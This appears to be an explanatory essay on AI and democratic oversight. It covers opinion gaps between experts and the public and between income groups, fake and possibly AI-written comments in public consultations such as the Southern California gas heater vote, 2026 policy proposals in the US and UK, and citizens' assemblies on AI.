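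AI experts and the public differ more in their views on AI than rich and poor people do. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared 5,410 adults with 1,013 people who had written or presented work at AI conferences. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts know more about AI, but many of them also earn their living from it. Similar shares of both groups, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts, worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

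Most American adults lack confidence in the institutions that would have to respond to an alarm about AI. In 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Low trust makes people readier to believe an alarm, but it also gives them less reason to raise one with officials.

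### Whose opinions become policy

A poll in which everyone counts equally may be a poor guide to what governments do. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. They compared the views of middle-income people, affluent people (those at the 90th income percentile) and organised interest groups with what the government did over the next four years. When about a fifth of affluent people supported a change, it happened about 18% of the time, and when four-fifths did, about 45%. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

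If policy mainly follows the preferences of affluent people, their isolation from synthetic media is a bigger problem than their share of the population would imply. Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that platforms must filter synthetic media by default. If affluent people see as much of it as everyone else and four-fifths of them want the rule, it has about a 45% chance of passing, based on Gilens and Page's figures. If they have moved to services that already filter it and only a fifth want the rule, the chance falls to 18%, however strongly the majority feels.

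The critics of Gilens and Page mostly dispute how much the rich and the middle class disagree. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the original statistical method tends to miss any influence average citizens have, because the two groups' opinions are so strongly correlated. The poor may still do worse than either group. Researchers have also found that policy responds unequally to different income groups in Germany and the Netherlands, where private money matters less in politics.

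On this evidence, elite isolation matters most for AI questions on which income groups disagree. They largely agree on whether AI will harm society, but upper-income Americans are twice as likely to expect to gain from it personally. A proposal to slow the release of new models would therefore divide income groups more than a proposal to make companies report accidents. The argument also depends on affluent people not caring about synthetic media that is absent from their feeds, although they could read about it in the newspaper.

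### Fake comments in public consultations

Consultations are the channel that AI-written text could damage most directly. Anyone can send a comment, and the effort of writing one used to show that the sender cared. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* cites a Yale study of five million cover letters on a freelancing website. As applicants began using AI, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51%, because a tailored letter no longer showed much about the applicant. Politicians face the same problem. In a field experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators. The legislators answered emails written by the language model GPT-3 nearly as often as emails written by students, a difference of less than two percentage points.

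Documented cases of mass AI-written comments are rarer than headlines suggest. The table lists what happened in each case separately from the evidence that AI wrote the comments.

| Case | What happened | Evidence that AI wrote the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho health insurance waiver, 2019 | A student sent 1,001 comments, more than half of the total | Conclusive, because he generated them and told the agency |
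| Southern California gas heaters, 2025 | A campaign firm generated more than 20,000 messages | Disputed. The firm sells AI tools but denies using them here |
| Bay Area water heaters, 2025–26 | A software firm sent at least 85 letters for a business group | Indirect. The firm advertises its use of AI |
| North Carolina gas pipeline | Two county commissioners replied to constituents who had sent nothing | None published |
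| Ohio clean energy, 2026 | Officials received seemingly fake comments | None published |
| Two federal telecoms proceedings | Regulators received 144 comments | A detector classed two as fully AI-generated |
| Federal research grants rule, 2026 | The press reported 500,000 comments, but there were about 164,000 | None. A web form let anyone inflate the count |

The Idaho case is the only one in which AI certainly wrote most of the comments, and it was a demonstration. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, generated them with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and told the agency so it could discard them. People he later tested could not tell the AI comments from human ones.

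The Southern California case had the largest stakes. The South Coast air district, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It expected the fees to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Its board normally receives a handful of comments on an item. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times story, reports that a public affairs consultant used a company called CiviClick to generate more than 20,000 opposing messages, and that the board then rejected the rules 7 to 5.

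The claim in that headline goes further than the evidence. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the people named on the messages and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Three out of five is compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the messages being false, and people who had never heard of the campaign may have been more or less inclined to reply. There were other signs of false messages, including an email that thanked the agency's own executive officer for opposing a rule his staff had written. But about 250 people also joined the board meeting, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Agency insiders thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the vote. The margin was two votes, so the messages could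 have decided the outcome, but nobody can show that they did.

In the Bay Area, the regulator's staff recommended delaying a similar rule by one year after receiving dozens of letters. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 of the letters came from a software company that the Bay Area Council, a business group, was paying. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the quarter of the campaign. Ten people whose names appeared on comments told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent them. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) describes similar suspicions but does not attribute the comments to AI.

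False identity seems to have done more harm in these cases than machine writing. A retired teacher who uses a chatbot to put her own objection into good English is taking part honestly, but a letter sent in the name of someone who never saw it is a fraud even if a person wrote it. People could produce such letters in bulk without AI. In 2021 the New York attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal proposal about internet regulation were fake. One college student had submitted more than seven million of them.

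There is also evidence of restraint. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran the comments in the two telecoms proceedings through Pangram's detector, which classed 91% as entirely human. Most came from companies and trade groups, however, and nobody was trying to simulate a crowd. (The institute's staff had Claude write the post, and they disclosed it.)

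### Whether the number of comments matters

Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who had to read public comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law on federal rulemaking does not require American agencies to consider the number of comments and focuses on the substance of the arguments. Stuart Shapiro, a former White House budget official, told Stat News that comment periods are "not a plebiscite" (*Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative*, 2026). Good arguments don't always prevail either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

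The count still matters outside the agency, because reporters use it to measure public feeling. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes how anyone who attached a file to a comment could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website would add that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tried it on a land management proposal, and the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. In September 2026, the government removed the question that allowed this. A local board of elected politicians, like the one in Southern California, may also respond to numbers in ways that a federal agency's lawyers would not.

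Officials have started to respond, though some of their measures miss the problem. A California law that entered the statute book on 30 September 2026 provides that AI systems are not members of the public under the state's open-meeting and public-records laws, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The California Legislature's analysis cites the South Coast vote as the reason for the bill. But those messages carried people's names, so a rule against comments from machines might not have excluded them, while confirming each sender's identity would have.

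Measures that deter AI-written submissions can also shut out the people who already take part least. Ireland's environmental information office, which hears appeals when public bodies refuse requests for information, stopped accepting appeals by email. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that long AI-written submissions with errors and irrelevant references were wasting staff time, although the office had no evidence of automated appeals. One official worried about people who were not "tech savvy". Each appeal also costs €50, which deters mass submissions but is much harder for a pensioner to afford than for a company.

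Chatbots could help those people too. Arsenault and Kreps (2026) note in *Whose voice counts?* that well-resourced groups with specialist knowledge have long dominated federal consultations. A language model can explain a dense proposal and help someone draft a useful reply, but experienced lobbyists may be better at using one.

Agencies can also make flooding a consultation with letters less effective by counting arguments instead of letters. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by the issues they raise, flag near-duplicates and publish how much weight each kind of comment gets. If 20,000 letters make the same three points, the agency answers those three points. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyse comments, and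 that former officials expect legal challenges to such methods. If a tool overlooked an unusual but important objection, the agency would miss the kind of warning that consultations are meant to bring to its attention.

### How each pattern would affect oversight

If affluent people avoid AI slop while the majority sees a great deal of it, warnings about AI laboratories might still work fairly well. Subscribers would go on reading investigations, and those who write to legislators or sit on company boards could act on them. Warnings about AI-generated content in feeds would be less effective. People with first-hand experience of scams and fabricated news would have to reach officials through the channels most cluttered with synthetic media, and newspapers that depend on subscriptions would have less reason to draw public and political attention to a problem their readers did not have. The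 majority might then regard AI policy as something other people had decided for them, which would weaken its legitimacy even if the policy was sound.

The chatbot surveys fit a different pattern, in which affluent people see the most AI because they choose to use it. These users would quickly notice if a chatbot became less accurate or started promoting products, and they would know whom to complain to. They would also have more to lose from rules that slowed the tools down. They might give priority to price, privacy and access to the newest models over job losses or the risks of unreleased systems. Poorer people would encounter AI mostly through the decisions of others, such as employers or welfare offices, and would have little reason to trust rules shaped by AI's main beneficiaries.

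Overseeing advanced AI would be especially hard if groups used equal amounts of AI but of unequal quality. People judge a technology by the version they have. Someone whose free chatbot misread a bus timetable may dismiss an engineer's warning about AI that improves itself, while a company director with the best model may dismiss complaints about errors as out of date. Each group would think it had good reason to discount the other's warnings. Most voters could then see a strict rule on advanced models as addressing a problem that doesn't exist.

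If a small minority of heavy users sees most synthetic media, typical rich and poor voters are in much the same position, so legitimacy would suffer least. It would be hard to get the subject onto the agenda, because most people would have no complaint and officials might mistake the few who did for an organised campaign. News avoidance would then matter more to oversight than synthetic media, since people who never see the news would miss a warning whatever else was in their feeds.

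### Two tests from 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, tests whether broad but poorly informed concern can reach the national agenda. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), the bill would also pause development of advanced AI. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, describes it as a project of progressive Democrats in Congress, who want their party's presidential candidates to take it up. Two weeks before the bill was introduced, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a Data for Progress poll in which 68% of likely voters supported the proposal. At about the same time, whistleblowers from leading AI companies were speaking publicly about catastrophic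 risks.

That 68% must include many people who do not follow AI closely, because only 48% of American adults told Pew that they had heard a lot about it. Even if all of that 48% supported the bill, at least 20 of the 68 points would have to come from people who had heard less. Likely voters are probably better informed than other adults, but even if 60% of them had heard a lot, the others would still account for at least eight points. Poorly informed people therefore helped to make the bill look popular. There is no sign that they asked for it, and Data for Progress, a progressive organisation, chose how to describe it. The bill has not become law. Supporting a bill in a poll takes little effort, and legislators know that few voters will change their vote over a question they had not considered before the poll.

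Britain's proposed Manchester Compact came from official monitoring of AI. On 29 November 2026 the director and the research director of the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as telling him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The next day he called for an international agreement, which he wants to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

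The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. Developers should tell governments and the public what they know and report incidents quickly. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. The reporting requirement would better alert citizens to problems, and independent experts would look for problems that citizens cannot see.

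Ordinary voters appear in this story almost only as the people the agreement would protect. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham had already asked the United Nations for global standards in September, hours after Donald Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), a petition from the British campaigners Open Rights Group, instead calls for bans on uses such as predicting crime and for limits on automated decisions about welfare and asylum, which affect poor people and migrants more than most. It had 114 of the 500 signatures the group was seeking. One small petition is weak evidence about public opinion, but the concerns of AI specialists got onto the prime minister's agenda more easily than those in the petition.

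Neither case shows that a divided audience changed the outcome. In Washington, politicians took up a concern most voters already shared, and in London, officials acted on expert advice before there was comparable public demand.

### Whether bad experience makes people more watchful

People who often see AI slop may be better overseers of AI than people who rarely see it. Someone who has seen her late father's face in a fake advertisement, for example, has experienced a harm that a newspaper subscriber has only read about. On this argument, heavy exposure would lead a majority to distrust AI companies and demand action, while the well-off would become complacent.

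Pew's results are mixed on whether people who encounter AI more are more pessimistic about it. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, and 48% of them expect AI to harm society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. But upper-income people also use chatbots more than others do, and they are the least pessimistic income group. People who have heard a lot about AI are about as likely to expect harm (39%) as those who have heard a little (41%). None of these questions measures how much synthetic media people see in their feeds.

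Party loyalty seems to shape opinion at least as much as experience does. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Synthetic media spread through both parties' feeds in those years, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. Democrats and Republicans now also differ on whether companies will develop AI responsibly, though they did not two years earlier.

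Someone who sees a hundred fake videos may decide that AI companies are careless, but will learn nothing from them about whether a laboratory tested its latest model for dangerous abilities. General suspicion can also make warnings less useful, because it helps people dismiss real evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend"). The majority who see a lot of AI-generated media could well be more worried than the people who opted out. For that worry to lead to oversight, they would still need a source they trusted and an official who would listen. Young adults, the most pessimistic group, are also among the least likely to follow the news every day.

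### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is one way to get informed opinions from people who do not follow the news. The organisers invite people at random, choose a group that matches the population on things like age and education, and pay them to spend several days hearing evidence and debating it. The group then votes on recommendations. Because the organisers choose and meet the participants, nobody can flood an assembly with synthetic comments.

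Small assemblies on AI have produced considered answers. In 2019, British researchers working with the country's data protection regulator ran two 18-person juries for five days each. The juries weighed AI systems that were more accurate against systems that could explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but for recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. A simple poll on whether AI should explain its decisions would probably have missed that distinction. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it convened 60 randomly selected citizens, who discussed AI and gave the government their recommendations.

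Companies have run similar exercises. Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for an online forum in 2023. Most participants accepted that a chatbot could draw on a person's past conversations without consent, as long as it told the person. The organisers' choice of questions limits participants' influence, because people who discuss how a chatbot should behave have no opportunity to say that a company should not build its next model.

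Random invitations do not remove the divide either, because most people decline. Climate Assembly UK sent letters to 30,000 households in 2019, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered for 110 places. The organisers could choose enough people without degrees to match the population, but those who volunteered were probably more interested in public affairs than those who did not. Payment, childcare and in-person visits would address some of the reasons people decline.

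Assemblies are also slow, and they address only the question they are given. They would be poor at detecting new problems, since a group that meets for three weekends cannot notice one that emerges later. They are better suited to setting rules for warnings, such as which incidents a company must report and who should hear about them first.

A citizens' assembly's effect on policy depends on what the government has promised to do with the result. In France, 150 citizens spent months on 149 climate proposals after President Emmanuel Macron had said he would pass them on "without filter". The government dropped or weakened many of them, and the members later rated its handling of their work 3.3 out of 10. In Ireland, 64% of a citizens' assembly voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. The government held a referendum on the constitutional ban the following year, and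 66% of voters chose to remove it. The referendum campaign also reached people who had never heard of the assembly, including many who did not usually follow politics. None of the assemblies on AI has led to a public vote.
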